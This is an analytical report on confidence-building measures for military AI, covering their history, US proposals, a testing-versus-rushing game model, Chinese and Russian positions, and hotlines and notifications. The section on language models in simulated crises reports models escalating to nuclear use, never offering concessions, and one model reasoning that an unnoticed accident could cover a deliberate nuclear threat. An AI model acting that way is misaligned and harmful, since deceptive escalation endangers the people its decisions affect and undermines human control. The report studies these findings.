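# Confidence-building measures for military AI, and whether unilateral commitments preserve American freedom of action

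## What confidence-building measures are and how they came to be proposed for military AI

A confidence-building measure (CBM) is a step that one or more states take to reduce mistrust and the risk of a war none of them wants. Governments may open a direct line between their capitals, give notice before a large exercise, or agree on how their warships will behave when they meet. Such steps help governments learn about each other's forces and help commanders know what to expect from the other side, usually without reducing the size or armament of those forces. The United States and the Soviet Union developed the practice after the Cuban missile crisis, with a hotline in 1963 and an agreement on incidents at sea in 1972, and the term entered diplomacy with the Helsinki conference of 1975.

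Starting in 2020, a small group of American researchers proposed confidence-building measures for military artificial intelligence (AI). The proposal rests on two claims. The first is that measures based on a shared interest in avoiding unintended war can build understanding and trust between the United States and rivals such as China and Russia. The second is that the United States can limit its promises to what it would do anyway, and so lose nothing if cooperation fails. An unintended war is one that no government decided on in advance. It results from an accident, a misreading or an escalation that leaders did not foresee.

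### Four kinds of measure

Marie-France Desjardins, who studied these measures in the 1990s, sorted them into four kinds. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre use the same categories in *AI and International Stability* (2021), a report for the Center for a New American Security, a research institute in Washington.

- Sharing information and keeping lines of communication open. A hotline belongs here, and so does a yearly exchange of figures on troops and equipment.
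- Inspections and observers. Officers from one state visit another's base or watch its exercise, and can compare what they see with what its government has told them.
- Rules for military operations, or "rules of the road". Captains and pilots know in advance how close they may pass and which manoeuvres the other side will take as a threat.
- Limits on readiness and operations. The 1999 Vienna Document, a European security agreement, caps how many exercises with more than 40,000 troops or 900 battle tanks a state may hold within three years.

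Ioana Puscas points out in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 study for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, that states have agreed to limits less often than to other confidence-building measures, at least in large multilateral settings.

It is less clear whether one state can build confidence by itself. Horowitz and Scharre count unilateral actions as confidence-building measures, alongside bilateral and multilateral ones. Puscas also allows for unilateral measures, but adds that states must develop and apply the procedures jointly for them to build trust. The question matters for the American proposal because it relies heavily on steps that one government can take alone.

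### How they differ from arms control

In arms control, governments agree to forgo or limit developing, fielding or using certain weapons, or certain applications of them. The Biological Weapons Convention does this by prohibiting its members from developing or stockpiling biological weapons. Its members have also agreed to a confidence-building measure, under which they send each other data on their research laboratories and biological defence programmes. This exchange doesn't require any laboratory to close, but it gives other governments less need to guess what the laboratories are doing.

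The line between confidence-building measures and arms control is not sharp. A cap on military exercises, for example, restrains an army without reducing its weapons. Governments also disagree about what the measures are for. In the UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons (weapons that select and attack targets without a further human decision), Pakistan has held that confidence-building measures complement binding rules and cannot replace them. Türkiye wanted to give the measures priority and proceed step by step. The United Kingdom told the same forum in 2023 that a treaty could not adequately reduce risk and build confidence. A government that supports these measures may therefore want them as a first step towards a treaty or in place of one.

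### What military AI covers, and why it is hard to ban or count

Military AI is a loose term for many kinds of software. Decision aids sort reports and suggest courses of action to commanders. Early-warning programs look for signs of a missile launch or of an army preparing to attack. Targeting software picks out vehicles or people in drone footage, and navigation software lets an uncrewed aircraft or boat carry out part of its mission without a human operator. Armed forces also use AI in recruiting, promotion and supply. Most current interest is in machine learning, in which a program works from patterns it finds in data rather than the programmer-written rules of older software.

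How much the same technical weakness matters depends on where it occurs. Puscas (2022), in an earlier framing paper of the same title, gives several examples. A logistics program that sends equipment to the wrong unit is a nuisance. But a failure could kill people or start a confrontation if an image classifier in a combat drone labels civilian buses as military vehicles, a navigation error takes a drone into a neighbour's airspace during a crisis, or an air-defence system fires at something that was never a threat. Puscas considers failures in nuclear operations the most serious of all.

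Horowitz and Scharre compare AI to general-purpose technologies such as the computer and the internal combustion engine, and contrast it with discrete ones such as missiles and submarines. This difference explains why the methods of nuclear arms control transfer badly to AI. Negotiators can define a missile, and inspectors can count missiles. But two drones of the same make may look identical and differ greatly in how much they do on their own, because the difference lies in code that outsiders cannot see and that a software update can change between inspections. A treaty that banned "AI" would also lack a stable definition, because people keep changing what they count as AI. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, recalls that people expected a machine that won at chess to be intelligent, then reclassified the achievement as mere programming once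 it happened.

None of this rules out narrower prohibitions. Lamberth and Scharre (2023), in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, call a total ban on military AI unworkable but think states could prohibit some applications if everyone knew which uses were banned and could check that others complied. Both conditions are hard to meet, and rules written early may not suit the weapons that develop. Horowitz and Scharre note that the great powers of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries foresaw dangers in poison gas and in weapons dropped from the air, but often wrote rules that did not fit these weapons as they matured. Confidence-building measures require less foresight. For example, two navies can agree to tell each other where they will test autonomous boats without defining autonomy or predicting what the boats will be able to do in ten years.

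### Accidents, escalation and the security dilemma

In this literature, an accident happens when a system does something that neither its designers nor its operators intended, because it malfunctioned or met conditions nobody had prepared it for. Inadvertent escalation happens when one side takes a step without meaning to widen a conflict and the other side responds as if it had meant to. The navigation failure that sends Puscas's drone astray is an accident, and it leads to inadvertent escalation if the neighbour shoots the drone down and moves troops to the border.

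Escalation can also happen without a malfunction. An autonomous patrol boat may follow its instructions and still fire when any sensible officer would have held back, because whoever wrote the instructions had not imagined the situation. The officers on the other side then cannot tell whether a government ordered the shot. Horowitz and Scharre concede that human forces raise the same difficulty. British and American soldiers fought the Battle of New Orleans after their governments' negotiators had signed a peace, because the news had not reached them. The difference is that a machine out of radio contact cannot be reasoned with or recalled, and an observer can infer even less from its programming than from a captain's known habits.

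Competition itself is a further source of danger. In a security dilemma, which the political scientist Robert Jervis described in a well-known 1978 account, steps that one state takes for its own safety make others feel less safe and provoke them to respond. Ordinarily, each side buys weapons for defence and the other reads the purchase as preparation for attack. Horowitz and Scharre apply the idea to test and evaluation, the procedures by which a military checks that a system works reliably and safely before using it. A government cannot see how far its rival has come with a new system and fears being second to field one, so it shortens its testing. The rival sees the system in service and shortens its own testing as well. Both end up with less reliable weapons than either would have chosen, and with a greater chance of the kind of accident described above.

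The evidence for this effect in the 2021 report is mostly analogy. Commercial pressure seems to have made accidents worse in self-driving cars and airliner autopilots, and competition may have hurried the use of poison gas in the First World War. Germany spent money on jet engines and ballistic missiles in the Second World War before either was mature, but that is an example of waste more than of accident. None of these cases involves a military fielding an untested AI system out of fear of a rival. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) points out that the competition need not be a real arms race, since the perception of a race can be enough to make states cut corners. But Horowitz stresses that militaries want their systems to work, and that doubts about whether anyone can fully validate AI in critical systems have slowed its adoption in the American forces. The balance between bureaucratic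 caution and fear of rivals probably shifts with circumstances. Horowitz and Scharre expect the pressure to be greatest just before and during a war, which is also when rivals will find it hardest to talk.

If the security dilemma arises partly from fear of what a rival might be doing, better information about the rival might ease it. This idea connects the dilemma to confidence-building measures.

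### From a journal article to a policy proposal

In September 2020 Horowitz, Kahn and Mahoney (2020), in *The Future of Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, considered the Cold War measures as a possible model for managing the risks of AI. They argue that until armed forces have fought with a new technology, states find it hard to be certain how it changes the unwritten rules of warfare, such as which actions count as a provocation. International dialogue could help states learn this faster and without relying entirely on combat. But after examining the conditions that produced the early measures, Horowitz and colleagues conclude that such measures will probably fail unless states adapt them to present conditions.

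Two further publications appeared on 12 January 2021, about a week before Joe Biden took office. One was the CNAS report by Horowitz and Scharre, which grew out of workshops in 2019 and 2020. Scharre had earlier led the Pentagon working group that drafted the department's directive on autonomy in weapons. The report covers more than a dozen possible measures, from talks between academics to a ban on uncrewed nuclear bombers, and gives the benefits and drawbacks of each. Horowitz and Scharre call these measures "preliminary concepts" for research and discussion and expressly decline to advocate any particular one, though later discussion sometimes treats the report as a programme.

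The other publication, *How Joe Biden can use confidence-building measures for military uses of AI* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2021), was addressed to the new president. Horowitz and Kahn saw an opening for international cooperation that would reduce the risk of inadvertent conflict, and wrote that the administration could take it "while still pursuing US military leadership".

The idea soon entered official advice when the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up, included confidence-building measures in its final report in March 2021. Horowitz and Scharre had both been consultants to the commission. Its first such recommendation was that the United States publicly affirm its existing policy that only humans can authorize the use of nuclear weapons, and then seek similar commitments from Russia and China. CNAS's *Transcript from Artificial Intelligence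 and the Role of Confidence-Building Measures* (2021) records how a panel of specialists received this recommendation. Kerstin Vignard of the UN disarmament institute liked it because it confirmed what Washington already did, and she thought a public declaration would press others to follow. Horowitz called it good strategy from a country that seldom says what it will not do. Because the United States trusted its ability to strike back after a nuclear attack, he saw no reason for it to take the risk of automating anything. Scharre treated the declaration as a minimum test, because if competitors would not join even a non-binding statement about machines and nuclear launch, he did not see how anyone would reach agreement on harder matters.

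Later proposals were firmer. In March 2023, shortly after a Chinese balloon over American territory had soured relations, CNAS's *U.S. and China Can Show World Leadership by Safeguarding Military AI* called on both countries to go beyond unilateral statements and develop shared measures. Horowitz worked on emerging capabilities at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024 and has since returned to the University of Pennsylvania. In 2026 he still describes confidence-building measures as building blocks, less formal than arms control, and still justifies them by the common interest in avoiding inadvertent war. But he adds that American worry about being overtaken by China may make Washington especially cautious about any measure that requires disclosure.

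### The two claims, step by step

The premises below are a reconstruction, because neither claim is set out step by step in these writings. Listing the premises separately lets a reader accept some and reject others. The claim about trust needs five premises.

- A1. The United States, China and Russia each want to avoid a war with one another that none of them has chosen, even though each is prepared to fight some wars on purpose.
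- A2. Military AI makes such a war more likely, through accidents, misread actions and hurried testing.
- A3. Ignorance and false beliefs about the other side cause a substantial part of that danger, so information, communication and agreed rules can reduce it.
- A4. Rivals can carry out such measures without trusting each other beforehand, and without giving up secrets or capabilities that they value more than the added safety.
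- A5. A government that watches a rival carry out a measure learns something reliable about the rival's intentions.
- Conclusion A. Confidence-building measures on military AI can lower the risk of unintended war and build understanding and trust between the United States and its rivals.

The argument depends most on A1, whose proponents know how it can fail. Horowitz and Scharre observe that the major powers have no clearly shared interests about conduct in cyberspace, which has made it hard to build trust or design rules there. The difficulty with A4, which Lamberth and Scharre take from the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, is that the openness that reassures a rival can also show it where to strike. Coe and Vaynman were writing about monitoring arms limits, though. An exchange of general statements reveals much less than an inspection does, so it may also reassure less.

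The claim about freedom of action has four premises.

- B1. Some conduct in military AI serves the United States whatever its rivals do. Keeping humans in charge of nuclear launch is the standard example, and thorough testing is another.
- B2. The United States can confine its public commitments to conduct of that kind.
- B3. American interests will not change so that the country later wants to do what it has forsworn, or, if they do, it can withdraw the promise cheaply.
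- B4. Making the promise brings no cost by another route, such as useful knowledge for rivals or pressure at home for more restraint than the country would choose.
- Conclusion B. If rivals refuse to reciprocate, or promise and then cheat, the United States is no worse off than if it had promised nothing.

The 2021 report directly supports B1. Horowitz and Scharre reason that a state that wants strict human control over its nuclear weapons for its own reasons need not verify what others do before it adopts the limit. B4 is less certain, and some of the doubts about it come from the same pages. If the United States shows other countries how to test military AI well, its adversaries may field better weapons. Democracies may also keep their agreements more faithfully than other states, which leaves them exposed if they hold back a capability in the belief that a rival is doing the same. Horowitz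 and Scharre describe the downsides of the mildest measures as "limited", so Conclusion B's claim that there are none is stronger than theirs.

Anyone who applies both claims to the same commitments must also assume C, that at least some promises that require the United States to give up nothing still inform or reassure its rivals. C does not follow from A or from B. A Chinese planner who already believes that American generals would never hand a launch decision to a machine gains little from hearing them promise it, and a planner who does not believe it may see no reason to change their mind because of a promise.

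## Whether rivals share an interest in preventing unintended war

No government wants a war that nobody chose, which gives premise A1 some support. But a government may still accept some risk of one if the risk brings an advantage or if avoiding it would mean falling behind. Whether the United States, China and Russia share an interest in preventing such a war in practice depends on where the danger comes from and what each would have to give up to reduce it.

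### How military AI could start or widen a war

Machine learning works best on cases that resemble its training examples, and wars provide few examples. Early warning of nuclear attack is the extreme case, because nobody has a large set of data on real attacks. Engineers would have to train a warning program on simulated ones, as Horowitz observes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, and any flaw in the simulation could pass into the program. In 1983 the Soviet warning system Oko, which used no machine learning, falsely reported incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, judged the alarm a malfunction and told his superiors so. An officer today might defer to a more impressive machine, a habit psychologists call automation bias. Horowitz expects the danger to be greatest early in a technology's life, when people overestimate how well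 it works.

Combat may also move faster than people can decide. Some Chinese scholars call that point a "battlefield singularity," and some Americans write of "hyperwar." Horowitz and Scharre argue in the CNAS report that armed forces could reach it without wanting to. If one navy's software can answer an attack in a second and the other navy's officers need a minute, the slower navy has a reason to hand its decisions to software too. After that, a mistaken shot can set off a series of replies before any officer has understood it. Trading programs, some of them fairly simple, have already interacted in unplanned ways in financial markets.

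Such speed can put pressure on nuclear forces that contain no AI. A government that fears losing a conventional war within hours may decide to launch its missiles on warning, before any enemy warhead has landed, or authorize commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* lists both among the less stable arrangements that faster warfare could encourage.

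Machines that are out of radio contact are hard to recall, which matters most at the end of a fight. If two governments agree to a ceasefire at noon but one side's underwater drones keep attacking until their next radio contact, the other government has to decide whether the agreement was sincere.

A state attacked by a rival's AI-enabled weapons must decide how to respond without knowing whether anyone ordered the attacks. Regan and Davidovic (2023) point out in *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons* that a state in doubt may assume hostile intent to protect itself. An apology may not remove the doubt, because a government that had ordered the attack would also have reason to call it a malfunction.

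These arguments concern mechanisms and don't rest on a record of crises caused by military AI. Horowitz accepts that the evidence on nuclear systems is still too limited to settle the disagreement over whether AI will increase the danger. Researchers have therefore turned to simulations.

### Language models in simulated crises

Several of these simulations use large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots. Armed forces are starting to use them to sort information and draft options for commanders. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) summarizes an early experiment in which five models ran imaginary countries through a 14-day crisis, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from negotiation to attack. All five were prone to sudden, unpredictable escalation.

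In a more elaborate test, Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Both players moved at the same time on each turn. Each announced what it intended to do, then chose one of 30 actions ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action could differ from the announcement.

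In every game, at least one side made nuclear threats or put its forces on alert. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. No model ever chose any of the eight concessions available. The mildest move any of them made was to return to the starting position, which they did 6.9% of the time. Deadlines made a large difference to GPT-5.2, which used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in all of those with a time limit, although the scenarios also differed in other ways.

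Payne's simulated accidents left rivals unsure whether an action had been ordered. With a small probability, the program replaced a player's move with a more aggressive one and told only that player, so the rival saw the action but could not tell whether it was deliberate. This happened at least once in 86% of games. In one game, Claude reasoned that its own accident, which the other side did not know was one, could give cover for a deliberate nuclear threat. Both times GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war, it had chosen a lesser nuclear step that an accident then escalated. An accident that two governments might survive in quiet times is much more dangerous once both have already escalated most of the way to all-out war.

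For *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues asked eight American and Chinese models for advice instead of running a game. They wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about crisis escalation, and gave each model every version of each scenario five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers recommending a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these recommendations were for threats, and no model recommended nuclear use in 2% or more of its answers.

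The inconsistency may be more worrying than the averages, because a staff officer who consulted a model once would not know whether it would answer differently the next time. All five answers to the same escalation question agreed only 43% of the time, and for 24% of the questions a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike raised the rate of nuclear recommendations by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and about 4 points for GPT and GLM.

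It is harder to say how much this supports premise A2, that military AI makes unintended war more likely. Neither study had people play the same games or answer the same questions, so neither can show that the models are worse than human leaders. An earlier US-China wargame by Lamparth and colleagues did compare models with national-security experts, and Jensen and colleagues report that the models could be more aggressive. Payne's games also had a winner and a loser, which may have led the models to treat a concession as a defeat. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of nuclear decisions, so the studies are better evidence about bad advice than about machines starting wars by themselves.

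### Losing a drone and losing a crew

Some evidence points the other way. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) tested whether the absence of a crew explains such differences.

He recruited 28 people with military experience, divided them into seven teams, and gave each team 30 minutes to plan an American response to a crisis between two invented countries. The scenarios differed only in what the enemy had shot down. For four teams it was an unarmed Predator drone, and for the other three it was a reconnaissance plane whose four occupants were killed. All three of the plane teams recommended military strikes, but none of the drone teams did. One drone team concluded, "We are not going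 to war over a Predator." The drone teams preferred diplomatic protests, threats of sanctions, fighter escorts for later flights or a show of force.

Seven games is a very small sample, but if three of the teams would have chosen strikes whatever they lost, the chance of exactly those three playing the crewed version was only 1 in 35. In a survey, 158 American officers also chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot survived.

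So replacing crews with machines may make some incidents safer. But Lin-Greenberg cautions, with support from another wargame, that leaders may be more willing to shoot drones down if they expect no retaliation. Drone owners also send them into disputes more readily, as he explains in MIT SHASS's *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*. If drones halved the chance that any one incident would escalate but tripled the number of incidents, the expected number of escalations would rise by half.

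His findings also concern the destruction of a machine, so they are of little use in predicting how a country would react if a machine killed its people. The anger and the demand for a response would presumably be as strong as ever. And a person was flying the Predator by remote control, so nobody in the scenario had to wonder whether its flight was intended.

### A game of testing and rushing

The pressure to skip testing differs from the other dangers because each government's choice depends on what it expects the other to choose. Thorough testing is slow. Regan and Davidovic describe the range of situations testers would need to cover as immense or even infinite, and testers must repeat part of the work whenever a weapon moves to a new environment. Regan and Davidovic recommend fielding such weapons gradually, but a government may not accept the delay if it thinks its rival is hurrying.

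A simple game shows when it will. Two states each decide whether to test a new system thoroughly or rush it into service. The table gives the payoffs to one state, and the other state faces the same choice. The numbers are invented, and higher is better.

| | Rival tests | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **State tests** | 4 | 0 |
| **State rushes** | 3 | 2 |

Let *p* be the chance, in the state's own estimate, that its rival will test.

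- Testing brings 4 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise, so it is worth 4*p*.
- Rushing brings 3 with probability *p* and 2 otherwise, so it is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*.
- Testing is at least as good when 4*p* ≥ 2 + *p*. That means 3*p* ≥ 2, or *p* ≥ 2/3.

Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Both states like mutual testing best, and neither would abandon it if it trusted the other to continue. But a state that sees a 60% chance that the other will test expects 2.4 from testing and 2.6 from rushing, so it rushes. If better information raised its estimate to 70%, it would expect 2.8 from testing and 2.7 from rushing, so it would test. A confidence-building measure that provided such information could change the outcome without changing what either government wants.

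If the payoff for rushing alone rises from 3 to 5, rushing is worth 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 3*p*, while testing is still worth 4*p*. The difference is 2 − *p*, which is at least 1 because *p* cannot exceed 1, so rushing is the better choice whatever the rival does. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Information no longer helps, because a state that was certain its rival would test would still rush. Both states would still prefer 4 each to 2 each, so they share an interest in the ordinary sense, but that interest does not lead either of them to test.

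The first version fits cases where an untested weapon is likely to fail and a few months' head start is worth little. Much peacetime procurement is probably like this, and so is nuclear early warning for a state whose forces could survive a first strike. The second version fits cases where whoever moves first might win before the other can adapt. Regan and Davidovic think AI encourages that belief, because operating at machine speed seems to offer a decisive advantage. War, or the approach of war, would also encourage it.

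The first game's threshold also depends on the penalty for being the only one to test. If a state that tests alone gets a payoff of 1 instead of 0, the threshold falls from two-thirds to one-half. Secure nuclear forces reduce the penalty in roughly this way, because a state that can always retaliate will not lose everything by fielding a new system late. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz extends his earlier point about American nuclear forces to nuclear-armed states in general, which is consistent with the game.

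It also means that two rivals may face different payoffs, in which case one government with a strong enough reason to rush can keep both from testing. Suppose one state would get 5 from rushing alone and the other only 3. The first will always rush. The second can predict this, so it expects 0 from testing and 2 from rushing. It rushes too, even though it would have been content to test.

The prisoner's dilemma has a partial way out if the two states face the choice repeatedly and each would respond to one act of rushing by rushing ever after. If a state values each round at a fraction *d* of the one before, testing is worth 4/(1 − *d*) and a single betrayal is worth 5 + 2*d*/(1 − *d*). Testing is worth at least as much as betrayal when *d* is at least 1/3, which is a low threshold. But each state must also be able to find out whether the other tested, which is harder because outsiders can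 learn little about testing from looking at a weapon.

### Why a government might keep some of the danger

Thomas Schelling, an economist who did much to shape American thinking about nuclear strategy, argued that a government can use the risk of unintended war to put pressure on a rival. A government cannot easily threaten to start a nuclear war that would destroy it, because nobody will believe the threat. But it can take steps that make such a war more likely to start unintentionally, and wait for the other side to back down. Schelling compared this to two climbers roped together, one of whom moves closer to the edge. A policy roundtable from RJISSF, a forum for scholars of international security, notes that the strategy assumes a strong possibility of inadvertent war. If two governments eliminated that possibility, they would also lose the leverage it gives them.

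In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) tested whether automation could supply that leverage. They gave members of the British Parliament and two samples of the British public a scenario in which Russia invades Estonia in 2030 and threatens a nuclear strike if NATO responds with missiles or aircraft. In one version Vladimir Putin would decide whether to launch, and in the other an AI system would launch automatically. All three studies produced some evidence that the automated threat was more credible or more effective, though the results were inconsistent. Members of the public thought automation made accidental nuclear use more likely, but the politicians did not.

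In the scenario, Western intelligence had confirmed that the system was switched on. A real government would struggle to prove that, so the experiment probably shows the threat at its strongest. Automated threats also increased public support for military spending more than vague threats did, which is a poor result for the country making them. Leaders also generally dislike giving up control over escalation, as *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* stresses.

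Still, the argument narrows premise A1. A government that wants to frighten its rival in a crisis gains nothing from a software fault that sinks a fishing boat in peacetime. It can want to prevent such accidents while keeping the option of frightening its rival. The shared interest should therefore be strongest for peacetime accidents and weakest in a crisis that one side has deliberately created.

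Secrecy raises a similar problem, especially for the weaker side. A country with fewer nuclear weapons depends more on keeping them hidden. AI could make them easier to find, since drones could watch mobile missile launchers and networks of sensors could track submarines. A government worried about this has good reason not to disclose where its systems operate or how well they work. If it's behind in AI, it may also want its rival to overestimate its capabilities. But a rival left guessing may rush, and in the first version of the game both states then end up with 2.

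### What Chinese and Russian officials have said

Chinese official texts describe the dangers of misread actions, machines that cannot be recalled and hurried testing in terms close to the American ones. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021) warns of strategic miscalculation and the escalation of conflicts. It calls for human control over weapon systems, with people able to suspend them at any time, and asks states to avoid "premature use" of technologies that could have serious consequences. China repeated much of this to the United Nations in 2025. The ministry's *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security* (2025) adds a proposal for a risk-based system of testing and assessment.

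The same papers also ask countries, especially major ones, to refrain from seeking "absolute military advantage" through AI, a demand that American proposals do not contain. The 2021 paper opposes using a lead in AI to undermine other countries' sovereignty and territorial security. In March 2026, Jiang Bin, a spokesperson for the Chinese defence ministry, explicitly directed this criticism at the United States. Responding to reports that the Pentagon wanted unrestricted access to American companies' AI, he warned of "technological runaway" and invoked *The Terminator*, according to TRT World's *China warns US military use of AI could breach ethical limits*. In this account, the danger is real and comes mainly from the United States, so the obvious remedy is American restraint. A notification system that left the American lead intact would address only part of the complaint.

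Some analysts suspect that China is also reluctant because of American patrols in nearby waters. American captains may keep their distance if they fear a collision. Rules that made encounters safer would make patrols easier to sustain, and Beijing might appear to accept the patrols as normal if it agreed to such rules. Li Shangfu, then China's defence minister, came close to this position in Singapore in June 2023, when he said that the best way to avoid incidents was for foreign warships and aircraft to stay away. The reasoning would apply equally to autonomous boats, but neither of the Chinese papers on military AI uses it, so it is safer to treat it as an inference from China's naval policy than as China's view of AI.

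The two governments may also mean different things by "risk". Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, argues that both see a trade-off between winning the AI competition and avoiding AI's dangers, particularly in nuclear decisions. She adds that China also considers AI a matter of regime and party security. A Chinese delegation could agree that AI is dangerous while thinking mainly about threats to Communist Party rule.

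Senior Chinese figures have, however, spoken in favour of talks and rules. At a forum in Beijing in September 2026, Defence Minister Dong Jun urged security dialogues on AI, better risk assessment and the sharing of experience, Business Standard reported. In November, after American and Chinese officers had met to discuss crisis communication, the defence ministry's spokesperson Chen Xi said that stable relations between the two armed forces served both countries' interests. Wang (2026) reported the remark in *国防部新闻发言人就近期涉军问题答记者问* for the state news agency Xinhua. In 2020, Fu Ying of Tsinghua University, a former vice foreign minister, published an article with the retired American general John Allen on how the two countries could work together to reduce the risks of AI.

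Dong and Chen were stating official policy, so their words show what Beijing wants others to hear, but not whether Chinese commanders would accept any particular rule. Still, a government that thought every confidence-building measure was a trap would have little reason to keep asking for dialogue in its own forums.

Russia's record is less encouraging. In a 2019 working paper for the UN talks on autonomous weapons, its delegation considered existing law adequate and emphasized that such weapons could make fewer errors than human operators. In 2018 Putin described an uncrewed underwater vehicle, now known as Poseidon, that would carry a very large nuclear weapon. The United States, by contrast, planned for a crew in its new B-21 bomber, partly because of the bomber's nuclear role. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz also describes the Soviet Perimeter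 system, which by most accounts would have passed launch authority to local commanders if it detected a nuclear attack and the General Staff did not respond. Specialists disagree about how the system worked and whether it was ever fully in service.

Russia's published nuclear doctrine of 2020 comes closer to Schelling's argument. Its principles of deterrence include unpredictability about the scale, time and place in which Russia might use its nuclear forces. A government that values such unpredictability has less to gain from measures meant to make its forces easier to predict. But the principles also include centralized state control over those forces, which a machine that acted without orders would violate.

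## The measures proposed and what each would ask of a state

The proposed measures for military AI range from publishing a document to keeping armed drones out of a stretch of sea. Two governments that both want to avoid accidents can still reject a measure because one of them would have to give up too much.

An uncrewed American vessel is crossing part of the South China Sea that China claims and the United States treats as international waters. A Chinese patrol ship approaches to take a look. The vessel's satellite link fails, and its software keeps it on the planned route. A few minutes later the vessel turns towards the patrol ship to avoid a fishing boat. The Chinese captain has radioed and heard nothing back, and does not know whether anyone is steering the vessel, whether it is armed, or how it will react if the patrol ship blocks its path. The American operators know only that they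 lost contact while a Chinese ship was nearby, so they may suspect jamming. CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026) raises a similar case, a collision between two countries' drone ships, and argues that talks beforehand would help both governments tell accidents from intended acts.

### Testing and safety research

The least demanding measures are meant to prevent the failure itself. Defence leaders could start by stating publicly that they insist on thorough testing. In the 2021 CNAS report, Horowitz and Scharre expect such statements to give officials who want more testing something to cite. They add that the statements carry more weight when a government also invests heavily in its test institutions.

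A defence ministry would go further by publishing its test procedures. It could describe how it tests AI systems in general and keep the technical details of particular weapons secret. The United States already handles legal reviews of new weapons this way. It urges other states to carry them out but does not share its own. In the stag hunt described earlier, publication might persuade a rival that the probability of the state testing exceeds the two-thirds threshold. But a ministry could publish a good procedure and skip much of it, and outsiders would struggle to notice.

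States could also agree on common standards for good testing, building on those companies and governments are developing for civilian AI. Horowitz and Scharre accept that nobody could enforce or verify these standards, but see them as something like-minded states could jointly support.

Better testing might have stopped the American vessel from turning towards the patrol ship. Once the link has failed, though, most testing measures are of no use to the captain. An exception would be a standard that required every uncrewed vessel to slow down and hold its position after losing contact, because a captain who believed that American vessels complied would know what to expect. A standard that set only a pass mark for reliability would not help in the same way.

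Joint civilian research on AI safety is further from the battlefield. Horowitz and Scharre compare it to the joint US-Soviet Apollo-Soyuz space mission of 1975. It would not help the captain that day, but it might eventually produce software that handles a lost link better. Chinese specialists seem most comfortable with measures this far from the battlefield. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a collection from Tsinghua University, Xiao Qian proposes joint discussions of AI evaluation and safety testing. Sun Chenghao wants the two countries to deepen the principles they already share on military matters rather than rush into substantive military dialogue or technical cooperation.

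### Notifications and a hotline

A state could commit to telling others when one of its systems malfunctions or behaves unexpectedly. It could also give notice before it sends autonomous systems into disputed waters. The Chinese captain would have known from such a notice that an uncrewed vessel was due, and a report afterwards would have given Beijing an explanation to compare with the patrol ship's own records.

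The first kind of notice discloses where the vessel is going, and the second may disclose how to make it fail. Reporting also depends on officials doing it properly. Puscas describes the data that members of the Biological Weapons Convention exchange as scant and inconsistent. Unwillingness to report is the larger cause, but some states lack trained staff. Others make mistakes because they run short of time or their agencies fail to coordinate, and an innocent mistake can create the doubts that the exchange was supposed to remove.

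In September 2026 Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposed a dedicated hotline between the American and Chinese armed forces for incidents involving AI. Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* pairs Jiang's proposals with those of Melanie Sisson, a senior fellow there. Both take part in a dialogue that Brookings and Tsinghua have run since 2019. According to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, Jiang worries especially about cyber operations. One country's defensive AI might respond automatically to suspicious activity, and the other country might mistake the response for an attack and retaliate before anyone understood what had happened. Over the hotline, a government could quickly say that an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation.

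The last of those messages may be the most useful, because a government can send it honestly within minutes. American officers would give up very little by telling their Chinese counterparts that they had lost the link, did not yet know why, and would like the patrol ship to keep clear.

But a hotline works only if somebody answers it, and Chinese officials refused American calls about the balloon in February 2023. The Straits Times reports that Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University is doubtful because, she says, nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the United States until the top leadership has settled on a response. That may take days, and the captain has only minutes. Both Jiang's hotline and the incident channel that the two governments agreed on in 2026 would therefore need duty officers with standing permission to receive a message and pass it to the ship. Without that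 permission, a hotline would be more useful after a shot, while leaders were still deciding whether to retaliate, than before one.

### Signals on the vessel itself

Horowitz and Scharre suggest marking autonomous systems with paint, lights, flags or radio broadcasts that show their degree of autonomy, so that a captain who cannot reach anyone might still learn this. They compare the markings to a fighter pilot tipping a wing to show the missiles underneath. They acknowledge the idea's weakness, which is that the other pilot can see the missiles, while a light that means "autonomous" is only a claim by the vessel's owner.

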